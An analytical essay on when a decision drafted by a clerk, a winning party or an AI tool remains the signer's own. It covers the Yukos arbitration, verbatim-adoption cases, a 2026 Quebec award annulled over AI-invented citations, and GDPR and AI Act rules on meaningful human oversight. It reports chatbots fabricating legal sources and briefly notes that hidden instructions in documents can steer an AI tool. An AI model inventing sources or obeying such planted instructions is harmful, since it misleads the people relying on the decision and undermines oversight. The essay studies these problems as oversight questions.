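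Proof of a secretary's involvement would not have been enough in any case. According to the New Law Journal, someone challenging an award for serious irregularity under English law must show that the irregularity falls within a closed list of categories and that it has caused, or will cause, substantial injustice. The law reserves this remedy for extreme cases.

### Should secretaries draft the reasons at all?

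George Bermann, a law professor at Columbia University, would draw the line much earlier. In the American proceedings to enforce the Yukos awards, he argued in *Expert Opinion of Professor George A. Bermann* (2015) that a tribunal's secretaries should not produce even a preliminary draft of the substantive parts of an award, however carefully the tribunal reviews it afterwards.

Richard Posner warned about judges who only edit. His warning supports such a strict rule because it applies equally to arbitrators, even those who edit carefully.

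Bermann also claimed that arbitration practitioners broadly agreed with him, citing a 2015 survey in which more than 87% of respondents opposed letting secretaries draft substantive parts of awards or discuss the merits with arbitrators. *The Fourth Man*, a blog post about Valasek's role, is sympathetic to Bermann but doubts that the survey settles what arbitrators do, because respondents may not have been candid. Opinion was more divided in a 2012 survey, in which 45.2% of respondents favoured letting secretaries draft parts of an award, although that question did not single out the substantive parts. Vlas cites several scholars who accept drafting under the tribunal's instructions and others who rule it out, and he concludes that no general prohibition exists.

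The rules and guidance that arbitrators work under also differ, as *P v Q* and the Yukos ruling show:

| Rules or guidance | Help that a secretary may give | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UNCITRAL arbitration rules, which governed the Yukos case | Nothing specified | The tribunal has discretion, but must decide personally |
| LCIA *Notes for Arbitrators* (2015) | Organising papers, pointing out legal authorities, keeping chronologies, sending letters | No delegation of the tribunal's authority |
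| *Young ICCA Guide on Arbitral Secretaries* (2014) | Legal research, summaries of evidence, attending deliberations, drafting "appropriate parts of the award" | Each arbitrator keeps a personal mandate, and the tribunal supervises |
| Note by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) on administrative secretaries | Support under the tribunal's control | No delegation of decisions, and no reliance on the secretary for an arbitrator's essential duties |

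The LCIA's list of a secretary's tasks is illustrative, so it doesn't clearly forbid drafting. The tribunal in *P v Q* said its secretary had stayed within the LCIA's notes while preparing draft orders. The LCIA's 2020 rules go further than the notes by requiring the parties to agree on a secretary's tasks.

All this guidance keeps the decision with the arbitrators and disagrees mainly over drafting. A ban on drafting by secretaries has the advantage that breaches are easier to detect, since timesheets, file histories and stylometry can show who wrote a text, while there is no comparable way to detect who decided. But the ban would also catch a tribunal that debated the case, gave its secretary detailed instructions and corrected the draft line by line, and it would not catch an arbitrator who took the outcome from a secretary's memo and then wrote the whole award personally.

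Even a direct statement about authorship can leave unclear who wrote what. When Venezuela tried to disqualify Fortier in another case, he answered that Valasek "did not write the tribunal's reasoning and conclusions" in the Yukos awards. *The Fourth Man* objects that the award has no separate section labelled "reasoning" or "conclusions", so the denial doesn't identify which pages Fortier wrote.

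### The duty to hear and the ban on asking

American courts faced the same difficulty in the 1930s, with a government official instead of an arbitrator. The Secretary of Agriculture had issued an order capping the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on what his staff told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear," so the order was invalid if the allegation was true.

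The official who makes the decision does not have to attend the hearing, and subordinates may collect, sift and analyse the evidence. But the official must consider and appraise that evidence before deciding.

The case went back for a trial on what the secretary, Henry Wallace, had done. He testified that he had dipped into the record, read the agents' written arguments and discussed the matter with his staff. When the case returned in 1938, the Supreme Court said courts should not probe an official's mental processes, and it did not hold that Wallace had done too little. It struck down the order because officials who had argued the government's side had prepared the findings, and the agents had never had a fair chance to answer them.

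The litigation continued over what should happen to the fees the court had impounded. Wallace again had to answer questions about how he had studied the record and consulted his subordinates. In 1941 the Supreme Court said he should never have been questioned about this. It compared him to a judge, who cannot be cross-examined about how he reached a judgment.

The 1936 rule therefore survives, but litigants can seldom use the most direct evidence that someone broke it. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the court held that where an official had made formal findings, challengers needed "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before they could question the official about the decision, even though such questions are the most likely to reveal misconduct.

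The secrecy is useful because arbitrators and judges need to be able to test an argument and drop it, or change their minds, without having to defend every step to the losing side. If losing parties could question them, many would, whether or not anything had gone wrong. But the same secrecy protects a judge who never read the file.

Arbitration has similar protections. The Yukos tribunal withheld the breakdown of Valasek's work, and the Dutch court would not hear his evidence. Before *P v Q* reached its main hearing, the English court refused to order the arbitrators to hand over their communications with the secretary. Rainey and Sharma accept that secrecy can make the necessary facts "virtually impossible to expose", but they don't think this justifies relying on inference. They recommend that parties agree on a secretary's role in advance. Puertas and Álvarez would have tribunals or institutions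 give the parties a general description of what a secretary did, which need not reveal the deliberations. Such a description would help show who wrote what, but not how carefully the arbitrators read it.

Challengers have a better chance when their evidence comes from outside the deliberations. Živković describes a 1989 Italian dispute, *Sacheri v. Robotto*, in which arbitrators with no legal training hired a lawyer to draft their award. They had admitted that they could decide only technical construction questions. Italy's Supreme Court treated this as handing over the decision, because the arbitrators could neither work out the legal ruling themselves nor critically examine the lawyer's draft. Nobody had to prove that they hadn't read the draft, since reading it would not have enabled them to assess it. Successful challenges over outside help are rare, though a Quebec court has annulled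 an award over the use of AI.

### When a judge copies one side's text

Judges sometimes sign findings that the winning party wrote, without changing the wording. This practice, called verbatim adoption, is risky because the drafter wants to win. It is also easier to investigate than the use of a clerk's draft, since the losing side can compare the judgment with the winner's draft.

In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), a woman who had applied to run a North Carolina town's recreation programme sued for sex discrimination. The trial judge sent the parties a short memorandum saying that she had won and why, then asked her lawyer to draft fuller findings. The city objected at length, and the judge's final version differed considerably from the lawyer's draft. The US Supreme Court criticised the practice of copying a winning party's draft word for word, but held that even copied findings count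 as the court's own. An appeals court can reverse them only if they are "clearly erroneous", meaning that after reviewing the evidence it is firmly convinced the trial judge made a mistake.

In this case, the judge delegated the writing but kept the decision. He had announced the result before the draft existed, and the losing side had a chance to challenge the draft. But the rule is broader than this case, because it also covers a judge who changes nothing in the draft.

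*Jefferson v. Upton* (2010) tested how far a judge can rely on an order drafted by one side. Lawrence Jefferson, who had been sentenced to death in Georgia, argued that his trial lawyers had failed to investigate a childhood head injury. The judge reviewing his case privately asked the state's lawyers to draft an order rejecting the claim. He didn't tell the defence about the request or give the state's lawyers his reasons. He then signed the order they sent, which described testimony from someone who had never testified.

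The Supreme Court said it had never approved a judge's copying of one side's proposed findings when the judge solicited them in private, gave the other side no opportunity to respond, or adopted them despite signs in the text that the judge may not have read them. It told the appeals court to reconsider whether the findings deserved the presumption of correctness that federal courts normally gave to state courts' findings, but it did not rule that the judge had failed to exercise judgment. The presumption matters because judges in places such as Harris County, Texas, have routinely signed prosecutors' proposed findings in death-penalty reviews.

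The imaginary testimony is unusually good evidence that the judge didn't compare the order with the record, because doing so should have revealed the error. A timesheet or a style analysis doesn't show what the judge did with the draft. The testimony still isn't conclusive, since a judge can read an order carefully and miss one false statement.

English judges look for signs that the trial judge considered the losing side's case. In *Crinion v IG Markets* (2013), a betting firm had sued two customers for unpaid losses, and about 94% of the words in the judgment came from the closing submissions of the firm's lawyer. The Court of Appeal strongly criticised the practice. Lord Justice Sedley remarked that computers had made such copying "seductively easy" to do and embarrassingly easy to demonstrate. Yet the court upheld the judgment because it was satisfied that the judge had weighed both cases.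 He had added some material of his own that addressed the customers' arguments. A judgment that left the losing side's main arguments unanswered would have been much less likely to survive the appeal.

Canada's Supreme Court presumes that judges act with integrity and impartiality. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre* (2013), the parents of a child who suffered brain damage at birth had won about $4 million at trial. The trial judge had copied 321 of his judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from their submissions. The Supreme Court held that to overturn a judgment for copying, a challenger needs strong evidence that would lead a reasonable, informed person to conclude that the judge did not consider the issues independently and impartially. Copying alone does not meet that test, even if the judge does not acknowledge the source.

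The trial judge had rejected some of the family's claims, and the Supreme Court took this as a sign of independent thought. This is some evidence, since it shows he didn't accept everything in the submissions. But a reviewer can reject a few points and leave the rest unexamined, and the court's own review of the merits suggests that the copied reasoning needed more scrutiny than it got. The court upheld liability against only one doctor. The other defendants escaped liability because they could appeal on the merits, which the loser of an arbitration usually can't do.

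## When is a decision drafted or scored by AI still a human decision in law?

In April 2026 a judge of the Superior Court of Quebec annulled an arbitration award because every legal source behind its reasoning was false (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026). Osman, a company that houses adults in care, had claimed about $1.2 million from the public health authority for 23 months in which it had places available and received nothing. Its contract required written notice of any dispute within 90 days, but the notice went out nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, heard both sides for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim as too late a month afterwards.

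Osman and its trade association, ARIHQ, asked the court to annul the award. They argued first that a contract may not shorten the time limits set by Quebec law. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because courts can't annul an award for a legal mistake. The arbitrator's result was also at least defensible, since Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a similar notice requirement against a building contractor. Osman won on the second argument, that the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision to an AI tool.

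### From false citations to a delegated decision

The award relied on five legal sources. One was a scholarly article that nobody could find. Three were court decisions that do not exist, and their reference numbers lead to unrelated cases. The fifth was an arbitration award that SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed does not exist. A real ruling with a similar number concerned a 30-day deadline set by statute, but the arbitrator had cited the nonexistent award for a deadline set by contract. The arbitrator mentioned other cases only when summarising the parties' arguments.

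Santé Québec, the health authority, objected that without an expert witness the court shouldn't conclude that the arbitrator had used AI or that the sources were invented. Sheehan applied the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not" and pointed out that the reference numbers alone were evidence that the sources were invented.

Sheehan then had to connect false sources to a breach of the arbitration procedure, since the use of AI is not on Quebec's closed list of grounds for annulment. The parties had chosen this arbitrator from a list of ten, so they were entitled to his decision. Writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. (Posner made much the same point about judges who only edit.) Arbitrators must also keep their deliberations secret, so they cannot discuss the case with outsiders. Sheehan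 concluded that arbitrators cannot delegate the drafting of their decisions to third parties. Since all the sources Jeanniot relied on were invented, he had probably delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result.

The last step is the weakest because five false references, though good evidence that nobody looked them up, don't show who chose the outcome. The arbitrator could have decided at the hearing that the notice was late and then asked a chatbot for reasons. In the Yukos case, a similar possibility helped to defeat Russia's challenge. That possibility matters less under Sheehan's approach, because an arbitrator who has a chatbot write the reasons has failed in a duty to the parties, even if he picked the winner himself.

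The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges, forbids them to delegate their decision-making power, whether to an assistant or to a computer program. Among other authorities, Sheehan quoted this passage to show that the Council clearly prohibits delegating the drafting of a decision to AI, but it doesn't quite support him. Judges' assistants often draft, so a rule that treats assistants and software alike can't by itself be a ban on drafting.

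The breach also had to matter to the result. Sheehan reasoned that a party could reasonably think a proper check would have made the arbitrator reconsider, and that the breach had therefore probably affected the outcome. "Probably" is generous, because the judge had himself cited a real appeal ruling that enforced a contractual notice period, and a careful arbitrator might have replaced the false references with that ruling and still dismissed the claim. But another dispute over the same issue had ended differently, so dismissal wasn't certain.

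### What the Quebec ruling still allows

Arbitrators in Quebec may use clerks, research assistants, translation and help with citations, provided they remain responsible for the drafting. Arbitration Matters' case note *Québec* stresses that AI use was not itself the ground for annulment. Sheehan expected some awards with wrong references or AI-assisted drafting to survive, for instance where the arbitrator had barely used the tool or the issue was minor. He added that a sound decision might also survive an ordinary appeal, where the court can examine the merits.

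Sheehan also distinguished an earlier line of cases about Chinook, an Excel-based tool that shows Canadian immigration officers information from an applicant's file. The Federal Court had rejected claims that the tool made the officers' decisions unfair, and Santé Québec relied on those rulings. Sheehan read them as depending on evidence that the officer had made the decision. According to the immigration department, Chinook contains no decision-making algorithm and assesses nothing. It organizes the file for the officer, whereas a chatbot asked for an award gives the arbitrator a finished argument for one side.

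The court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, and Santé Québec does not appear to have appealed, so the ruling is one trial judge's view, on unusually bad facts. Administrative Law Matters' *You Couldn't Make it Up* is by a writer who thinks AI could help officials explain their decisions better than they would alone, but who had warned that a lazy decision-maker might let it decide. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases.

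The American case *LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how weak the evidence can be without them. LaPaglia, a customer who had lost an arbitration against Valve, the company behind the Steam games store, asked a federal court in California to throw out the award, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to write it. He said it contained facts that nobody had put in evidence. The arbitrator had issued it about two weeks after the final written arguments, with a holiday coming up, and had once told the parties about using AI to write a short article. LaPaglia's lawyers had also asked ChatGPT about a passage from the award, and it answered that the passage looked machine-written.

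ChatGPT's opinion is very weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising AI text. Speed is ambiguous, since an arbitrator can write 29 pages in two weeks without AI. The unsupported facts are the most useful evidence, although people also misremember evidence. The court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether using it would have mattered.

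### Who notices when a judge uses AI?

Judges have had the same trouble as arbitrators. In June 2025 Judge Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholders' lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The next month a defence lawyer wrote to him, listing quotations in the opinion that did not appear in the cited cases and cases whose outcomes it misstated. Neals withdrew the opinion and later explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for research and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks. The errors in Judge Wingate's order in Mississippi also came to light through the lawyers in the case, when the state's lawyers compared the order with the file.

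National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?* describes a larger, unresolved Canadian case, a Quebec fraud judgment of more than $120 million that the newspaper La Presse reported on in March 2026. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment cites Supreme Court of Canada cases that do not exist. National Magazine notes that nobody has established whether AI was responsible. A judge who doesn't use a chatbot can also end up citing a false case by copying the citation from a party's brief. David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, guards against this by asking the parties for copies of the decisions they cite, because a whole judgment is much harder to invent than a case name.

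A judge in the Argentine province of Chubut sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. His written ruling contained an AI tool's message that point IV had been re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste. The appeal judges found the message when they reviewed the case. In October 2025, they annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial before a different judge.

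The line proves that a machine rewrote at least one part of the ruling and that nobody reread that part properly. It is weaker evidence of who decided to convict the man. "Re-edited" suggests the judge gave the tool an earlier version, which could have been his own reasoning or text the tool had just produced.

| Decision | Who raised the problem | What gave it away | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec arbitration award | The losing side | Five false legal sources | A court annulled it |
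| Neals's opinion | A defence lawyer | False quotations and misreported outcomes | The judge withdrew it |
| Wingate's order | The state's lawyers | Wrong plaintiffs, invented quotations from the statute | The judge replaced it |
| Quebec fraud judgment | The defendants | Supreme Court cases that allegedly don't exist | On appeal, AI use unconfirmed |
| Argentine conviction | The appeal judges | A chatbot's message left in the text | The appeal court annulled it |

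In four of the five cases, the losing side raised the problem and had a reason to check every line. None of the decisions came to light through a timesheet, a software record or a colleague's report. A judge who took the outcome from a chatbot and then corrected the citations would not be in this table, nor would one whose errors hurt someone without a lawyer. National Magazine notes that counts of false citations in general likewise include only those that a judge or other adjudicator caught and wrote about.

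American judges are immune from damages claims over their judicial acts, so a losing party who suspects that AI made the decision normally has to appeal, relying on any signs of AI use in the decision's text.

### Quebec's line between describing and judging

In September 2026, just over four months after Sheehan's ruling, Quebec's courts published rules for their judges. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that the La Presse story about the fraud judgment helped create a sense of urgency. The rules are recommendations (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026), but the four chief judges who signed them declared that generative AI cannot do the work of judging "even in part".

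Tribunaux québécois' *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advises judges not to use AI for legal reasoning, for weighing evidence or credibility, for deciding the outcome, or for drafting any part of the analysis. This is stricter than anything the same courts expect of clerks. Judges may consider AI for a few supporting tasks:

- correcting or translating the language of their own texts, except draft judgments
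- building a chronology from facts the judge has already identified
- summarising a document or testimony in purely descriptive terms
- finding information inside a specific document
- administrative work unconnected with judicial reasoning

The judge has to verify everything against the source. The courts also warn against giving the tool the parties' documents unchecked, because a document can contain hidden instructions that influence it. To influence a human clerk in the same way, a party would have to bribe or deceive the clerk.

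The scheme depends on separating descriptive selection, which means reporting what someone said and in what order, from normative selection, which means deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible. AI may help with the first, but the second belongs to the judge alone. The two are hard to separate in practice because any summary leaves things out, and choosing what to leave out is partly a judgment about what matters. In the Dutch experiment with judicial assistants, a memo swayed the judges through emphasis alone. A judge who checked such a memo against the file would find each statement true and could still miss the slant.

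In practice, the confidentiality rules may limit judges' use of AI more than the distinction between description and selection does. Judges shouldn't give an AI tool draft judgments, notes on a pending case or legally protected information, and the courts admit that very little material from a deliberation falls outside those categories. They also say that no approved tool is available yet. That is a little surprising given the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* (2025) and its trial of specialised chatbots to support judges, which began in autumn 2025 according to the Comité d'action's *Répertoire d'initiatives IA dans les tribunaux* (2026). If a tool is approved, it will matter far more whether judges can tell description from selection.

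An optional checklist at the end comes closest to providing the evidence that was missing in the Yukos and Quebec arbitrations. Judges can use it to check whether they formed an analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its output as the starting point for their reasons, and kept a record of that analysis. A dated note written before the draft existed would show that the view in the note didn't come from the draft. But the checklist isn't binding, and it gives the losing side no right to see the note.

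The Canadian Judicial Council updated its guidelines in October 2026 and now sorts judges' uses of AI into permitted, limited and prohibited categories, according to Vernier (2026) in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*.

### The European test: was a human meaningfully involved?

Article 22 of the European General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions can include refusing a loan or ending someone's work. The right has exceptions where the person consents, a contract needs such a decision or the law authorises it. Even where consent or a contract allows automation, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision.

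Whether Article 22 applies then depends on the meaning of "solely". The EU's data protection regulators said in guidelines they revised in 2018 that a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. An employee who routinely applies a computer's output without influencing the result doesn't count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also want companies to record how much humans take part, and at what stage.

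This is close to a legal definition of nominal oversight, though an employee can meet all these conditions and still follow every recommendation.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had shut several drivers out of its app after its software flagged signs of fraud. The company argued that people made these decisions, because at least two members of a specialist risk team had to agree before it removed a driver permanently. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it because Uber had failed to show that the employees' part was more than a symbolic act. Uber hadn't explained their qualifications or knowledge, and nobody had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person.

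Two signatures were therefore not enough. In the Yukos case, also decided by a Dutch appeal court within about three years of this one, Russia had to prove that the arbitrators had accepted their assistant's drafts without judging them, and it couldn't get the evidence. Uber, by contrast, held the evidence about its own staff, and the court counted the gaps against the company. It is nearly impossible to prove that a stranger failed to think, but an employer can at least describe who its reviewers are, what they look at and how often they disagree with the software.

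Even so, the Amsterdam court found only that Uber hadn't shown that its employees did more than approve everything blindly. Companies with better records might pass the same test with reviewers who are no more attentive.

### When the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells the score to lenders. After a bank refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

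The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. It relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score counted only as preparation, the applicant would have nobody to question, because the agency could say it hadn't decided anything and the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked.

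This approach looks at what usually follows from a score, so nobody has to prove what a loan officer was thinking. Like any agreement rate, however, it is a flawed test of whether lenders have ceded their judgment. They might refuse nearly everyone with a poor score because they have examined the files and nearly all are bad risks. The ruling makes more sense as a rule about who must answer questions, since it lets a person challenge a score that settles most cases whether or not a conscientious loan officer also looked at it.

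The same reasoning could apply to other drafters, such as a firm that ranks job applicants for employers who interview only those at the top. It applies less easily to long written drafts, because a reader can accept part of a draft and has no single number to follow. It is also of limited use against judges, since the GDPR does not let data protection regulators supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

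Britain has since changed its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, puts into statute the regulators' idea that a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (automated evaluation of a person). Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

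The Act also allows most significant automated decisions, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A company now has less reason to appoint a nominal reviewer, because it can admit that the software decides. But the person who reviews a decision on request can also defer to the software instead of exercising real judgment.

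The ICO's guidance on AI gives the most practical account of what a reviewer should do. Reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider factors it left out, and have the authority and competence to overrule it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its outputs, the regulator may treat their decisions as solely automated. Routine agreement alone doesn't make a decision solely automated, but the organisation then needs more than a signature as evidence that the reviewer assessed the output.

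### A duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act regulates the system before anyone makes a decision with it. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

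High-risk AI includes tools meant for credit scoring, for hiring, or for helping judges or arbitrators research facts and law or apply the law to a case. A general chatbot is harder to classify because the category depends largely on the purpose its maker intended. An arbitrator who pastes a file into one may therefore be outside the rules written for judicial AI.

The Act can also exempt a system that only does preparatory work or improves something a person has already finished, provided it doesn't materially influence the decision. After SCHUFA and the Dutch memo experiment, the label "preparatory" seems an unreliable guide to how much a document influences its reader.

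Article 14 requires that someone be able to override the system, so a screen with a clear warning, a full explanation and a large "reject" button can comply even if nobody ever presses the button. The Act requires more when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. As Uber's case showed, adding a second person helps only if both people look.

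None of this is binding yet, because an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

### Could AI logs show what secrecy hides?

The regimes differ most in who has to bring the evidence.

| Test | Who needs evidence | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Yukos ruling | The losing party | The arbitrators accepted drafts without judging them |
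| Quebec ruling on AI | The losing party | The arbitrator probably handed over the reasoning, and it mattered |
| GDPR, as applied to Uber | The company | Competent staff had a real influence on the decision |
| GDPR, as applied to SCHUFA | The person affected | Lenders draw strongly on the score |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's maker | People are able to understand, override and stop it |

A conversation with a chatbot leaves a record, at least for a while, whereas a conversation between a judge and a clerk usually doesn't. With that record, a court could answer some of the questions that Russia could not. The Hague court wanted to know whether the assistant had written on his own authority or on instructions. An AI drafter's instructions are in the prompt. An arbitrator who typed "write reasons for dismissing this claim because the notice was late" had settled on a result before the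 draft existed. One who uploaded both sides' arguments, asked who should win and signed the answer ten minutes later would have to explain how the decision was still their own.

Even a complete chatbot log may not show whether a person or an AI made the decision. Someone who asks the chatbot who should win may already have decided and want to test the conclusion, while a result stated in a prompt may have come from a different tool earlier.

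The larger obstacle is getting access to the prompts. Courts that protect the secrecy of deliberations would probably treat a judge's prompts as part of them, just as the Yukos tribunal refused to break down its assistant's hours. A losing party could reply that secrecy shouldn't cover what the decision-maker chose to tell an outside company. Sheehan's judgment gives that reply some support, since he warned that a decision-maker who feeds a case into an AI tool may breach the secrecy of deliberations. But he didn't have to rule on access to prompts, because the false citations were enough to decide the case.

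The logs that European law will require are also narrower than a prompt history. Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must automatically record events that help people spot risks and monitor the system. Remote biometric identification is the only use for which the Act specifies that the log must identify the people who verified the result. A log for a credit score or a draft judgment could comply even if it showed when the system ran but nothing the reviewer did next.

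Organisations must keep these logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. In the Quebec case, the losing side filed its challenge about three months after the award, and the court heard it seven months after the award. By then, a log kept only for the minimum period could have been deleted, unless someone had asked for it when the case began.

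## What can the text of a decision reveal about whether its signer judged?

Even without logs or access to the deliberations, the losing side can compare the decision with an earlier draft, look for mistakes that a reader should have caught, and analyse the writing style. An unusually thorough comparison of drafts and signed decisions covers death-penalty cases in Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston.

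A prisoner on death row in Texas can apply for habeas corpus review, which lets a court consider evidence from outside the trial. A typical claim is that the trial lawyer never investigated the prisoner's mental illness. Both sides send the trial judge proposed findings, which are numbered statements of fact and law. The judge must then make findings and recommend whether to grant relief. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals makes the final decision but usually defers to the judge's findings, and federal courts also defer to them later.

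In *The Problem of “Rubber-Stamping” in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018) used the available records from 1995 onwards to compare the findings that judges signed with those that prosecutors had proposed. They had the documents needed to compare 199 sets of findings. Prosecutors had opposed relief in 191 of these, which they call contested.

| What the researchers counted | Result |
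|---|---|
| Judge adopted all the prosecutors' findings verbatim | 183 of 191 sets (96%) |
| Heading still called them the prosecution's proposed findings | 167 of 191 sets |
| Judge wrote original work when recommending against relief | 2 of 185 sets |
| Judge adopted every finding in every case | 34 of 40 judges with full data |
| Records confirm a live hearing | 25 of 191 sets |

In 16 of the 183 sets, the judge made only cosmetic changes, such as a new title or a different order. Judges recommended relief in only six contested sets.

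High agreement on the outcome proves little, because many of the prisoners' claims may have been weak. But the judges also agreed with the details. The prosecutors proposed 21,275 findings in total, or about 111 per set. If a judge independently accepted 99% of such findings, the chance of accepting all 111 would be 0.99 to the power of 111, or about a third. In fact, judges accepted every finding in 96% of the sets. This calculation exaggerates the contrast, since many findings are undisputed and a judge who accepts one is likely to accept related ones. Even so, perfect agreement on long, contested documents is surprising if the judges were checking each statement.

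The judges may have signed partly because they shared the prosecutors' beliefs. At least 37 of the 47 judges who signed findings had once worked for the county's district attorney. A judge who reads every page and always believes the prosecution signs the same text as a judge who reads nothing. The judges also had no law clerks to help them write long orders, so signing was much easier than rewriting.

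The study can't give a catch rate, because nobody independently established which findings were wrong. But in at least one case, a federal court later re-examined the evidence. Martin Draughon, who had killed someone while fleeing a robbery, said he had fired above the crowd. His new ballistics expert found signs that the bullet had ricocheted. The judge rejected this evidence without a hearing by signing the prosecution's findings. The federal court held a hearing, found that Draughon's trial lawyer should have presented such evidence, and granted relief.

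### Mistakes that survived the signature

Steiker and colleagues also looked for signs, including dates, that judges hadn't read what they signed. One judge signed 169 findings on the day prosecutors filed them, although the record included a four-day hearing. In Roger McGowen's case, the judge signed the findings six days before prosecutors filed them. The prosecutors had probably given him a copy privately, since sticky notes in other files mention such deliveries. In one note, a prosecutor asks a clerk not to send the findings up because "I will give judge a copy".

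Judge Renee Magee signed the prosecution's supplementary findings against Ray Freeney 13 days before the deadline, before Freeney had submitted his own. Judge Denise Bradley signed findings against a prisoner named Thompson a day after prosecutors filed them and ten days before Thompson filed his. The case belonged to another judge, who later signed an identical copy. Bradley then withdrew her order, saying she had "signed in error".

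The documents contain other signs. The 99 findings against Kevin Kincy had several numbering mistakes, including one on the last page just above the judge's signature. In Dexter Johnson's case, the heading described the findings as the trial court's own, but a line-by-line comparison showed that they were the prosecution's text, with the same numbering mistake. On another set of findings, the judge wrote, "I think I've previously signed this".

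The 254 findings against Anthony Medina repeatedly misspelled the name of one of his trial lawyers, Jack Millin. The same misspelling appeared in a sworn statement by Millin's co-counsel, who had worked with him before, so the researchers concluded that the prosecution had written the statement as well. Medina had also complained that his lawyers never obtained records of his good behaviour in jail. The findings relied on his lead lawyer's claim that this was a tactical choice, because juries rarely care about such evidence. The trial transcript contradicts that claim. The lawyer had tried to tell the jury about Medina's good behaviour, and the prosecution had stopped him because he had no evidence for it. The article discloses that Marcus represents Medina in federal court, but anyone can check the spelling and the transcript.

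The judge in Steven Butler's case rejected Butler's claim of intellectual disability, relying heavily on a psychologist named George Denkowski. The state's licensing board later disciplined Denkowski, who agreed to stop evaluating death-row prisoners for intellectual disability. The appeals court sent the case back so that the judge could reconsider. The judge asked only the prosecution for new findings and signed them unchanged. In at least 19 of them, the prosecution had merely deleted the word "credible" from references to Denkowski's affidavit.

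The Court of Criminal Appeals accepted nearly all of these results. It noticed that the findings against Thompson misdescribed a witness's testimony, and in another case it declined to adopt one numbered finding, so someone there read at least some of the drafts. But it scrutinized rulings for prisoners much more closely. In Eric Cathey's case, a trial judge held a five-day hearing and adopted the prisoner's findings on her last day in office. The appeals court rejected them in a lengthy opinion that mentioned the timing. It had accepted findings for the prosecution from other departing judges without mentioning the timing. Trial judges who signed the prosecution's draft therefore had little reason to fear a reversal.

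The practice extends beyond Harris County. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Rubberstamping* describes a 2017 case in Bexar County, where a judge adopted prosecutors' findings against Juan Castillo the day after receiving them and changed only the signature line.

### Which signs are strong evidence?

A feature of a signed order is strong evidence that the judge didn't read the draft if judges who do read their drafts would rarely sign an order with that feature. Suppose half the judges in a court read their drafts and sign 60% of them unchanged, while the other half sign every draft unread and unchanged. About 63% of the unchanged orders would then be unread (1 ÷ 1.6), only a little more than the half we started with. Now suppose every draft contains an obvious mistake, and judges who read miss it 10% of the time. About 91% of the orders that still contain the mistake would be unread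 (1 ÷ 1.1).

These percentages are made up, but they illustrate why a surviving mistake can be more informative than hundreds of matching paragraphs. The table ranks the Harris County signs roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Sign | What it suggests | How a conscientious judge could leave it |
|---|---|---|
| The text matches the draft | The judge didn't write it | By agreeing with all of it |
| The prosecution's heading is still there | Nobody prepared a separate order | By treating the heading as a formality |
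| Numbers or names are wrong | Nobody proofread it | By reading for substance |
| A central claim contradicts the file | Nobody compared that claim with the file | By missing one claim among hundreds |
| The judge signed before the other side responded | The judge didn't consider that response | By relying on similar arguments made earlier |
| The judge signed in someone else's case | The judge had no reason to have studied the case | Hardly at all |

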